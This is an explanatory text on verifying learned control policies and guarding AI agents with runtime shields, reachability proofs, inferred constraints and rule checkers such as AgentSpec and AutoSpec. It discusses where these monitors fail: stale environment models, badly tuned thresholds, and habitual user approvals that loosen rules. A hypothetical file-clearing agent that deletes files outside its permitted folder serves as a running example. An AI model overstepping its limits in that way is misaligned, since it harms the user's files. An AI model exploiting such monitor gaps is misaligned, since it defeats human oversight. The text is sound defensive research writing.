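These figures come from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, in which Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal studied teams of simulated drones. In the main experiment, five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, send each other messages, and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations matched 78.2 percent of the networks' actions. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 features by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours, and the trees matched 97.9 percent.

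Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random elements. The trees met 16 of 18 required properties, including all five about safety. The two failures concerned capturing every target in time and dividing up roles. The formula above couldn't show that the networks shared these properties, so the researchers ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes.

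| Event | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone breaks the boundary rule | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the figures for capturing all the targets differ by 4.4. This may be because only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares, while 68 percent occurred in crowded areas, where the drones had the most messages to deal with. As with Craven's elevators, most of the disagreements occurred where they did little harm, though the method doesn't ensure this.

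The simulations are good evidence about drones that start in random positions, but Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that drones that start bunched together or near the boundary might collide more often. The figures for the trees are estimates too. PRISM could not handle the whole team at once, so it checked collisions between two drones at a time and used statistics from 1,000 earlier runs to represent the others. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a guaranteed bound. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in those statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points. That alone exceeds their 1 percent limit on collisions, so they are wrong to write that the total would still be well below it.

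The evidence about the networks would be just as strong without the extracted trees, because it comes entirely from running the networks. The trees are more useful for choosing what to test. An auditor can trace the paths, which involve 8 to 15 nodes out of thousands, to the leaves where collisions are most likely, and then start the networks in those situations.

### Letting the rules act

When the extracted rules replace the network, the agent runs the same rules that the proof covers. But a proof about many steps has to account for every situation the rules could lead to. The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows whole ranges of situations instead of single ones.

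Suppose that a storeroom must stay between 17 and 24 degrees. The rule is to turn the heater on if the temperature is below 20 and otherwise to leave it off. In one minute, the heater warms the room by 1 to 2 degrees, and without it the room cools by 0.5 to 1 degree. The room starts at some temperature from 18 to 23 degrees. There are infinitely many such temperatures, but the rule divides them into two ranges:

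18 to 20 degrees → heater on → 19 to 22 degrees

20 to 23 degrees → heater off → 19 to 22.5 degrees

After a minute, the room is between 19 and 22.5 degrees. This is within the starting range of 18 to 23 degrees, so the same calculation applies to every later minute. The starting range is therefore an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the heating and cooling figures are right, the room will never get too hot or too cold under this rule.

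*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies reachability analysis to decision trees that control simulated machines. With several quantities instead of one, the ranges become boxes. The tree cuts each box into pieces, one for each leaf that the box overlaps. The program then uses the environment's equations to move each piece forward one step, and draws a new box around the result. The new box may be slightly too large and include situations that never arise, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof but "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

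The test used six cart-pole policies with nearly perfect average scores, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one it got no further than step 27. Earlier proofs for cart-pole trees had covered only the first 10 steps, and all six policies pass that shorter check.

Some of these verdicts were correct, since König and colleagues found real failures for two of the three VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing the problem. At that rate, a machine that restarted from a random position every second would fail about once every three months.

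VESPA also tries to repair the trees. It traces each failing box back through the steps that led to it, starts half of the new training runs from there, and verifies the retrained tree. König and colleagues tested this on mountain car, in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the original trees passed. After up to five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reached the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

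The 60 runs behind that result began from only six different trees. The same procedure without the failing cases succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so further training and repeated checks produced much of the improvement. "Safe" in this task meant reaching the goal on time, which is closer to doing the job well than to avoiding harm.

On cart-pole, retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93. No run reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, possibly because the retraining runs stopped at step 200. Mountain car involves only two quantities and cart-pole only four, and verification takes more work as the number of quantities and the size of the tree grow.

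### Letting the rules override the network

Replacing a network with rules often makes the agent worse at its task, as it did with the simulated robots. A shield can keep most of the network's skill by overriding the network only when there is no proof that its action is safe.

Suppose a network now controls the storeroom's heater and tries to heat when electricity is cheap. Before each action, the shield calculates which temperatures could result. If they all lie between 18 and 23 degrees, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield uses the rule's action.

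- At 20.5 degrees, the network proposes heating. The room would reach 21.5 to 22.5 degrees, so the shield allows it, although the rule would have left the heater off.
- At 22 degrees, the network proposes heating again. The room could reach 24 degrees, so the shield leaves the heater off and the room cools to between 21 and 21.5 degrees.

The room stays between 18 and 23 degrees whichever action the shield chooses, even if the network proposes heating every minute. The shield intervened the second time because the proof doesn't cover temperatures above 23, but this wasn't strictly necessary, since the room is allowed to reach 24.

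Zhu and colleagues build shields of this kind automatically. Their main example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright:

1. Write a sketch, here "action = a × angle + b × speed", with a and b left open.
2. Search for the numbers. The algorithm makes small random changes to a and b, runs the resulting programs, and moves towards values that bring their actions closer to the network's. Reaching an unsafe state carries a heavy penalty. One search produced −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × speed, which pushes the pendulum back when it leans.
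3. Look for a proof. A solver searches for a function E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. If it finds one, the program can't reach an unsafe state, because E would have to rise above zero on the way. The states where E is zero or negative form the invariant.
4. Deal with gaps. If the solver finds no such function, the algorithm tries again with a smaller region of starting states. Once it has a proof for one region, it picks a starting state outside the invariant and looks for another program to cover it. The results become the branches of a single if-then program.
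5. Install the shield. At each step, it predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the network acts. If not, the program does.

The "counterexamples" in step 4 are starting states that no proof covers yet, and the program might handle some of them safely. The search can also go on forever, although it finished on every system that Zhu and colleagues tried.

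### The pendulum and the oscillator

In the main pendulum test, the pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. The algorithm needed three branches to cover every starting state. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone reached an unsafe state in 60 runs. With the shield, it never did, and the shield overrode only 65 of the five million decisions.

The shield prevented every unsafe run across the 15 systems tested. On seven of them, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows four of the other eight, with the average number of steps each took to settle.

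| System | Quantities | Unsafe runs without shield, out of 1,000 | Interventions | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Convoy of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The last two columns show why the network is worth keeping. The program was safe by itself, but it took almost three times as long to settle on cart-pole.

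The oscillator was much harder. Its network often kept it near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and the shield overrode almost 2 percent of the network's decisions. The checks also added 21 percent to the running time. Zhu and colleagues found that 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe action, so about 24,000 were unnecessary. They attribute these to the penalty in step 2, because the network led to so many unsafe states that the search put more weight on avoiding them than on resembling the network.

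In the convoy, the network often proposed another unsafe action immediately after the shield corrected the last one. The shield had to keep intervening until the cars were back in a situation the network could handle. Recording long runs of interventions like this shows engineers where the network needs more training.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The shield's guarantee depends on a stated safety property, a model of how the environment responds to actions, and a proof that the program keeps the modelled system safe. The network only guided the search for the program, so the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

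That guidance can still be valuable. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly failed to train a simple formula directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, but quickly found one that worked when they used a trained network as a guide. They also expected a program that resembles the network to interrupt the network less often. But a program that resembles it poorly is an equally safe shield, as long as the proof succeeds.

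Later work drops the imitation because the network itself may be unsafe. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) start from a standard control formula and adjust it to earn more reward in the cases where it isn't yet safe. The program that takes over in their shield is therefore not extracted from the network.

The file-clearing agent doesn't need an extracted rule for this purpose either. Its shield can keep any file when it is unclear whether deleting it is allowed, since keeping a file never violates "never delete files outside the temporary folder". Finding a safe substitute is difficult only when doing nothing is dangerous, as with a pendulum about to fall.

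### Cheaper shields

Checking the invariant at each step means evaluating a long polynomial, which can be slow. Shi and colleagues replaced this check with a simple comparison. Their shield intervenes if the network's command differs from the formula's by more than a fixed threshold, such as 0.59 for a small drone.

Across eight systems, this shield used on average 2.2 times less running time and 3.9 times less memory than Zhu and colleagues' shield. It also intervened less often, an average of 313 times per system compared with 473. Neither shield allowed an unsafe run in 1,000 attempts on any system.

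The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Zhu and colleagues' shield checks that the predicted next state is inside a proven invariant. Shi and colleagues verified only the formula, using a linear approximation of the environment, and chose the threshold by testing values in simulation. They did not prove that a command close to a safe command is also safe. The evidence for the combined system is therefore the 1,000 runs without a failure, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

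A shield with a poorly chosen threshold can be worse than no shield. With randomly chosen thresholds, an average of 11.7 percent of runs were unsafe, compared with 7.9 percent for the networks without a shield.

In these tests, even the well-tuned shield removed most of the networks' speed advantage. The systems took an average of 13.3 steps to settle with the networks alone, 23.6 with the shield added, and 25.1 with the shield's own formula alone.

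### When the model is wrong

Suppose someone fits the storeroom with a stronger heater that can warm it by up to 4 degrees a minute. At 20.9 degrees, the network proposes heating. The shield still assumes a rise of at most 2 degrees, so it predicts at most 22.9 degrees and allows the action. The room could then reach 24.9 degrees. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the old heater.

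Zhu and colleagues tested cases where engineers know about such a change and build a new shield for the same network. These tests used larger networks, which took at least 1,500 seconds to train.

| Change | Unsafe runs without shield, out of 1,000 | Time to build the new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
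| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new shields prevented all the unsafe behaviour, and building one was much quicker than training a new network. But someone has to notice the change and supply the new equations. Until then, the old shield keeps running without a valid guarantee, much as the amiodarone alert kept checking for an identifier that the hospital no longer used.

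A model can also be slightly wrong from the start. Zhu and colleagues simplified the pendulum's equations so that the solver could handle them, and divided time into steps of a hundredth of a second. Their method allows for random disturbances up to a fixed size, which can account for some of the error if the engineers choose that size well.

Engineers often lack reliable equations and have to estimate from data how likely each outcome is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that relying on a single best estimate can lead to more failures than the shield is supposed to allow. The paper's shield instead uses the worst case from a range of probabilities.

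For example, suppose that the agent may take at most a 4 percent risk of failure from here on. An action leads to situation A with a probability of about 85 percent, and otherwise to situation B. The risk of failure is 1 percent after A and 20 percent after B. With the best estimate, the total risk is

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.85%

and the shield allows the action. But if the data show only that the probability of A is between 80 and 90 percent, the risk could be as high as

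0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%

and the shield blocks it. More data would narrow the range and might let the shield allow the action again. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a given set of ranges, the shield allows exactly those policies that stay within the risk limit in the worst case. The guarantee for the real environment is only as strong as the confidence that the true probabilities lie within those ranges.

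Other shields update their models while the agent acts. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities of moving between states, but it needs a full list of states and possible transitions in advance, and it assumes that the environment doesn't change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with hidden changes in how the environment behaves. Its shield reduced safety violations compared with other methods, but only in simulation and using data collected beforehand. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) has a probabilistic guarantee that holds only if the learned model's estimates of its own error are accurate.

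The specification may also need updating when the environment changes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to repair a shield's specification automatically, tested on a simulated mine pump and the video game Seaquest. In a safety-critical system, automatic repair needs supervision. An auditor would want to know whether the software had revised an assumption about the environment or weakened the rule about what must never happen.

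König and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need a formal proof and that no probabilistic guarantee is enough. This is reasonable when engineers know the equations exactly, as they do for a simulated cart-pole. When they have to estimate the equations from data, a proof can't be more certain than the estimates it starts from. A guarantee that includes this uncertainty may then be less misleading than a proof that leaves it out.

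### Verifying the network itself

Verifying the network directly, when possible, avoids the gap between rules and network. This is easy for the file-clearing agent. A check for files outside the temporary folder that can score above zero finds the thesis chapter as a counterexample, without any extracted rules.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the tools for checks of this kind, which concern a single decision, as the most mature. A typical property is that a robot never chooses to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. Some tools search for an input that violates the property. Others calculate limits on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, as Thrun's method did, and split the region if the limits are too loose to settle the question. Verifying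 such a property is NP-hard, as is checking an extracted rule.

Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action is harder still. On one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs. A method that relied partly on sampling covered 90.5 percent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. The faster method is useful for deciding where to retrain a network or place a shield, but it can't show that the remaining inputs are safe.

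Checking decisions one at a time also gives little information about where a series of them will lead. A robot that never drives into an obstacle straight ahead may still steer itself into a corner where every move causes a collision. To rule this out, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of the environment and follow both over many steps, so it needs the same kind of model as a shield. The calculated ranges also tend to widen with each step until they are too loose to prove anything. Zhu and colleagues tried the leading network verifiers of the day on their control tasks and found them ineffective over unlimited time, so they verified a simpler program instead.

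According to Marzari and colleagues, combining a network with a separately verified safety certificate shifts the work of verification but doesn't remove it. The work can still be much easier, because a formula with two numbers is far easier to verify than a network with thousands of weights. A shield must also stay in place as long as the network is in use, whereas a network that passes direct verification can run without one.

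Direct verification is least developed for transformers. Many verifiers rely on a network being piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but a transformer's attention mechanism isn't. A transformer's next action can also depend on a history of any length, so a verifier would have to consider every history that could lead to the current situation. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem.

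## Can constraints be inferred from what an agent does and avoids?

A shield needs a safety property, which someone usually has to write. Two lines of research try to infer constraints from recorded behaviour instead. Specification mining assumes that what programs commonly do is correct. Inverse constraint learning infers that actions are forbidden if an agent passed them up even though they were rewarding. Both methods can recover real constraints from good and varied behaviour, but they can also permit bad actions because the agent often took them, or forbid acceptable ones because the agent missed the chance to take them.

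### Mining rules from running programs

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) illustrates the idea with a server program that communicates through a connection point called a socket. The program should create the socket, prepare it for connections, exchange data with each client, and close it. In one case, a bug makes the program quit without closing the socket. If that case is rare, most recorded runs still follow the correct order.

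The mining program works in four steps:

1. Record each call to the socket functions, along with the values it uses.
2. Pick out small groups of calls that share data, such as all the calls on one socket, and replace the particular values with standard names so that similar groups look alike.
3. Learn a state machine that can produce these sequences, and record how often each transition occurs.
4. Remove the transitions that a run is unlikely to use.

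An expert then checks the state machine, and a verification tool can use it to search for bugs. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, describes the method as a "vote" on the common behaviour.

No method can infer constraints from recorded runs in every case. If the runs may contain errors, any set of runs is compatible with any rule. Even correct runs can leave the rule uncertain. If they show a program reading from a connection one, two or three times, the limit might be three, or there might be no limit. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold that no method is guaranteed to find the right state machine from correct examples alone, however many it receives.

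They tested their miner on programs for X11, a windowing system, using a rule about copying and pasting. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. Several recorded runs broke this rule, and the miner failed to find it when trained on all the runs. To remove the faulty runs, the researchers added 16 programs one at a time. An expert approved the rule mined from the first program and then examined every later program that broke the current rule.

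| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| First program, checked by the expert | 1 |
| Obeyed the current rule, no inspection needed | 4 |
| Broke it because the rule was too narrow | 6 |
| Broke it because of a bug | 2 |
| Broke it harmlessly, using the selection for another purpose | 3 |

The final rule closely matched the official guidelines. But only two of the 11 violations were bugs, and the expert had to inspect 12 of the 16 programs.

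A vote would work poorly for the file-clearing agent because two of its six deletions in the ten-file test were outside the temporary folder, which is too many to dismiss as rare.

### Constraints that explain a detour

Inverse constraint learning also considers what the agent could have gained by acting differently. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert who takes the upper of two bridges, even though the lower one is quicker, because the lower one has a lion on it. An observer who knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing about the lion.

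Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a formula. The probability that an agent takes a particular path is

e^(β × reward) / Z, if the path breaks no constraint

0, if it breaks one

Here β measures how closely the agent pursues reward, and Z is the sum of e^(β × reward) over all permitted paths. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A new constraint removes some paths, which lowers Z and makes every remaining path more likely. The constraint that best explains the recorded paths is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any path the agent took. The search starts with no constraints and adds the best one at each step until the improvement becomes too small.

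Suppose that a robot moves around these eight cells:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E | Goal | F |

It moves up, down, left or right, loses one point per move, and never enters a cell twice. That leaves six routes to the goal. The shortest takes two moves and goes through E. On all ten recorded trips, however, the robot goes through A, B and C, which takes four moves. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

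| Forbidden cells | Possible routes | Probability of the observed route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9.4% |
| D | 4 | 9.6% |
| E | 2 | 88% |
| D and E | 1 | 100% |

The search forbids E first. To decide when to stop, Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch between the predicted and recorded paths, which in this example equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability in the last column. Forbidding E reduces the mismatch from 2.37 to 0.13, and forbidding D as well reduces it to 0. With the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the search would also forbid D, although the robot may have avoided D only because it was out of the way. With β = 2, the detour through D would be so unlikely that the search would not forbid D. Whether the search forbids D therefore depends on a guess about how closely the robot pursues reward.

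### Forbidden or merely unrewarding?

The robot may avoid E because it loses ten points for crossing a rough floor there, not because E is forbidden. The observed route would again have a probability of 88 percent, so the recorded trips fit this explanation as well as they fit a ban. The difference matters when the task changes. If a new task offers 50 points for reaching the goal in two moves, the robot should cross E if the floor is merely rough, but not if E is forbidden.

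Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods in this field generally assume the reward is known. That assumption doesn't suit the file-clearing network, which learned from examples of correct actions and never had a reward.

One solution is to learn the reward in a setting without the constraint. Scobee and Sastry first estimated the reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Their method found the obstacle in the middle but also marked three cells where there was none.

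In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn preferences and constraints together. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled trips, the method correctly inferred that the water cells were forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary cells that no traveller had visited.

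### How much variety is needed

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that a constraint learned from one task can forbid "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior". They use several tasks that share a constraint, because an expert with a different goal may have a reason to enter a state it didn't visit in the first task.

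In one test, the learner had to infer the walls of a maze. The method inferred false walls when it learned from only one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It recovered the walls approximately when it learned from all ten tasks together. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the results did not work.

Identifying a constraint exactly requires far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of situations and actions (32 in the eight-cell grid), provided that no policy is a mixture of the others and the constraint reduces every expert's reward. They consider this impractical and also prove a weaker result, that a constraint learned from enough randomly chosen tasks can keep an agent nearly as safe as the experts on average across new tasks of the same kind. Because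 this result only covers the average, the agent could still be unsafe on an unusual task.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need to know the reward because it permits much less behaviour. Its constraints limit averages, such as the expected number of near misses per trip. If two drivers both stay within such a limit, so does someone who copies each of them half the time. The method permits only behaviour whose averages are mixtures of the demonstrated ones, and the paper proves that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues object that such an agent can only replay what experts did and may do very badly on a new task. Both are right, because the demonstrations don't show whether other behaviour is safe. The designer therefore has to choose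 between risking harm and blocking useful actions.

### Carrying a constraint to another agent or task

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden cells with a neural network that estimates whether an action is permitted. Their method trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current estimate. It then adjusts the network to permit the expert's actions and forbid the agent's where the two differ, with a penalty for forbidding too much. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to stay out of a region behind its starting point.

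They then applied the learned constraint to a simpler robot with a different task, and to the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both new agents performed as well as experts. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented every violation, but agents trained with them earned less reward than one trained with no constraint, apparently because these constraints forbade too much. All three methods would have scored equally on violations alone. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues therefore measures both violations and the reward an agent earns before its first violation. It uses simulated experts because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey. In some of its easier environments, agents with inferred constraints outperformed the experts, which had trained with the true constraints.

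Learned constraints transfer most easily when only the start and goal change. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot that had learned to avoid four cups still avoided them on the way to a new target.

A constraint inferred from one machine's behaviour may not suit another machine, even when the inference method works perfectly. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the inferred constraint covers failure itself and every situation from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid it. Suppose a van at full speed needs 20 metres to stop. A safe driver never heads for a tree at that speed from 15 metres away, so the inferred constraint forbids this as well as hitting the tree. A small cart that can stop in two metres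 would keep much further from the tree than necessary if it followed the same constraint.

By contrast, a constraint learned from a very agile cart covers little more than the tree. Qadri and colleagues show that this is enough for a van that plans its whole route around the constraint. But it isn't enough for a guard that checks only the next moment, because the guard detects the danger too late for the van to stop. They suggest collecting demonstrations from several different machines and keeping only what all the inferred constraints forbid, which should come close to the tree.

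*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Its method learns how the machine moves, then generates paths near the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward and treats them as examples of violations. In simulations, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. But it assumes the expert found the best permitted path nearby. If the expert missed a better path through inattention, the method would count that path as evidence of a constraint.

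### Learning from a flawed agent

Most of these methods assume that the demonstrator obeys the constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a path that breaks a constraint has zero probability, so one violation among thousands of runs rules that constraint out. Once the file-clearing agent has deleted one thesis chapter, the search can no longer return "never delete files outside the temporary folder". Specification mining can ignore a rare violation, but it may also discard correct behaviour that is equally rare, such as the steps for handling an unusual error.

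Kim and colleagues allow for imperfect experts. When they added random errors to the expert's actions, their agent was still as safe as the expert and earned more reward. But they guarantee safety only relative to the expert, so if the expert breaks the true constraint five times in a hundred trips, the agent may break it about as often.

The agent's omissions cause the opposite error. If each deletion earns a point, the file-clearing network gave up a point by keeping the file left over from today's download. The search could infer a ban on deleting such files, even though the owner wants them deleted. Like the exact rule, this constraint would be useless as a guard for the same network, because it permits every deletion in the recorded runs.

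One remedy is to learn from someone more reliable than the agent. Suppose the owner sorts the same ten files by hand, and each ban the search produces may depend on only one predicate. The owner deletes four files, all of them in the temporary folder and none in use by a program. The search would therefore ban deleting any file that is outside the folder or in use, which gives the short rule. As a guard, that rule stops all of the network's harmful deletions except that of the rescued draft.

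Labelling failures also helps because an action marked as harmful, such as the thesis deletion, becomes evidence for a ban instead of evidence against one. AutoSpec takes this approach, learning rules for language-model agents from labelled traces. Labels also help separate forbidden actions from unrewarding ones, since they don't depend on what the agent preferred. But Zhang and colleagues point out that collecting examples of unsafe behaviour from real machines can be difficult or dangerous.

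Human review can settle questions that the recordings leave open, such as whether the robot may enter D. But the reviewer needs a readable constraint, and the newer methods often produce a neural network, which would itself need rule extraction. Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler constraint that could depend only on a simulated robot's speed or position. The method then recovered the true limits, and a person could check them on a graph. However, the researchers had to know in advance that the constraint depended on speed or position.

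## Can language-model agents be governed by learned rules?

Learned rules can stop a language-model agent from taking many harmful actions, but only those that the rules' predicates can recognise. Programs can now work out which predicates to combine by comparing safe and unsafe traces, which are recordings of what an agent observed and did. People still have to write the predicates and label the traces. For agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, taking the rules from the company's written policy is often simpler.

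### Where a rule can intercept an agent

A language model only produces text, so developers put it inside a program that gives it tools, such as a function that deletes files. To use a tool, the model writes its name and the details, such as which file to delete. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes its next request. The program can check each request before running the tool, without access to the model's weights.

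Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. If a language model ran the file-clearing agent, one rule might be:

```
rule @protect_documents
trigger  delete_file
check    !in_temporary_folder
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the model tries to delete a file outside the temporary folder, the program requests the owner's approval first. It could instead stop the agent, take a preset action, or prompt the model to reconsider. AgentSpec can also apply rules after a tool has returned its result, but that would be too late to prevent the deletion.

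In Wang and colleagues' test, a simulated household robot with hand-written rules carried out none of the hazardous tasks. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything except objects on a list, which included houseplants but not laptops. The rule depends on the list's accuracy, since the robot couldn't water a plant that was missing from it.

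### How AutoSpec revises a rule

Expert-written rules can be too strict or too lax. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec rules on traces from agents that ran Python code and from simulated household robots. The code rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace. The household rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces.

AutoSpec corrects such rules automatically. It starts with the experts' rules, a set of predicates, and traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then works in rounds:

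1. Run the current rules on every trace. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule applies to any step in it.
2. Collect the mistakes, which are safe traces that the rules blocked and unsafe traces that they allowed.
3. Find the smallest combination of predicates that holds for the wrongly allowed traces but not for the wrongly blocked ones.
4. Use those predicates to edit the rules. An edit can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new rule.
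5. Score each edited version on the labelled traces. Keep the best one if it improves on the current rules, and otherwise stop.

Step 3 uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical formulas. The resulting formula only suggests which predicates to try in step 4. Without such suggestions there would be too many edits to test, since 24 predicates already form 2,024 groups of three.

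One of the paper's examples starts with a rule that blocks every destructive command:

destructive command → block

This rule stops harmless deletions of temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

destructive command, and not a temporary file → block

The new version misses programs that delete a whole folder with a Python function called shutil.rmtree. AutoSpec therefore adds a second rule:

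program uses shutil.rmtree → block

A reader can trace each edit to the mistakes that prompted it. But the second rule has no exception for temporary files, so it would block a program that used the same function to clear the temporary folder. AutoSpec would correct this only if the labelled traces included such a program. The first rule's exception would also let the agent delete the draft rescued from a crash, which is in that folder.

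### How well the revised rules work

Ma and colleagues used 291 traces, 191 from code agents and 100 from household robots. They measured precision, the share of blocked traces that really were unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe traces that the rules blocked. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares the F1 scores. The classifier is a language model that labelled each trace after seeing five safe and five unsafe examples. For the last column, AutoSpec learned from 70 percent of the traces and was scored on the other 30 percent.

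| Domain | Experts' rules | Classifier | AutoSpec, main result | AutoSpec, 30 percent unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.698 | 0.813 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robots | 0.493 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

The last column is the better guide to future performance, because the main results may not come from traces that were new to AutoSpec, although the paper says they do. The household error counts only add up if the test included all 52 unsafe traces in the data, which would have left no unsafe ones to learn from, and both main results equal AutoSpec's final scores on its training traces. On the unseen household traces, the rules missed one unsafe trace in nine, and one alarm in five was false. That test had only about 30 traces, so a few different cases could have changed the score noticeably. It also doesn't show whether the household rules are more accurate than the classifier.

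The code test may have been too easy. A language model was told to write safe programs that imitated the unsafe categories without triggering the security predicates, and the test then used the same predicates to separate safe programs from unsafe ones. Ordinary work probably triggers them more often, for example when a developer deletes an old version of a system file on purpose.

Ten practitioners rated the rules and the classifier's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for the classifier. The gap was wider for ease of correction (4.83 and 2.73) and trust (4.80 and 2.77). The practitioners saw the right answer for each trace and didn't have to find any mistakes, so their ratings show that they liked the rules but not whether they could audit them. Ratings can also differ from understanding, since people in earlier experiments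 rated a written policy as more usable than a tree they understood better.

### Who supplies the predicates and labels

AutoSpec could use only predicates written in advance, 16 to 24 per domain. If none of them separates a safe case from an unsafe one, as with the file-clearing agent's old thumbnail and rescued draft, no edit to the rules can separate the two, however many labelled traces there are. Ma and colleagues point out that the remaining mistakes show where a new predicate would help. Someone still has to work out what that predicate should test, just as the owner had to think of "no other copy exists" for the ripple-down rules.

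People labelled the traces by hand for these experiments. For everyday use, Ma and colleagues suggest taking labels from users who approve or reject an agent's requests. But *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites research showing that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those requests are no doubt harmless, but if a user approves a harmful one out of habit, AutoSpec would treat the rule that blocked it as mistaken and look for an exception to let similar actions through.

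### Predicting a violation before it happens

An AgentSpec rule usually intervenes just before a forbidden action, which can be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the rule is checked only at the ten-minute mark, the robot has no time to walk back. ProbGuard instead estimates how likely the agent is to reach a forbidden state and intervenes when the risk gets too high.

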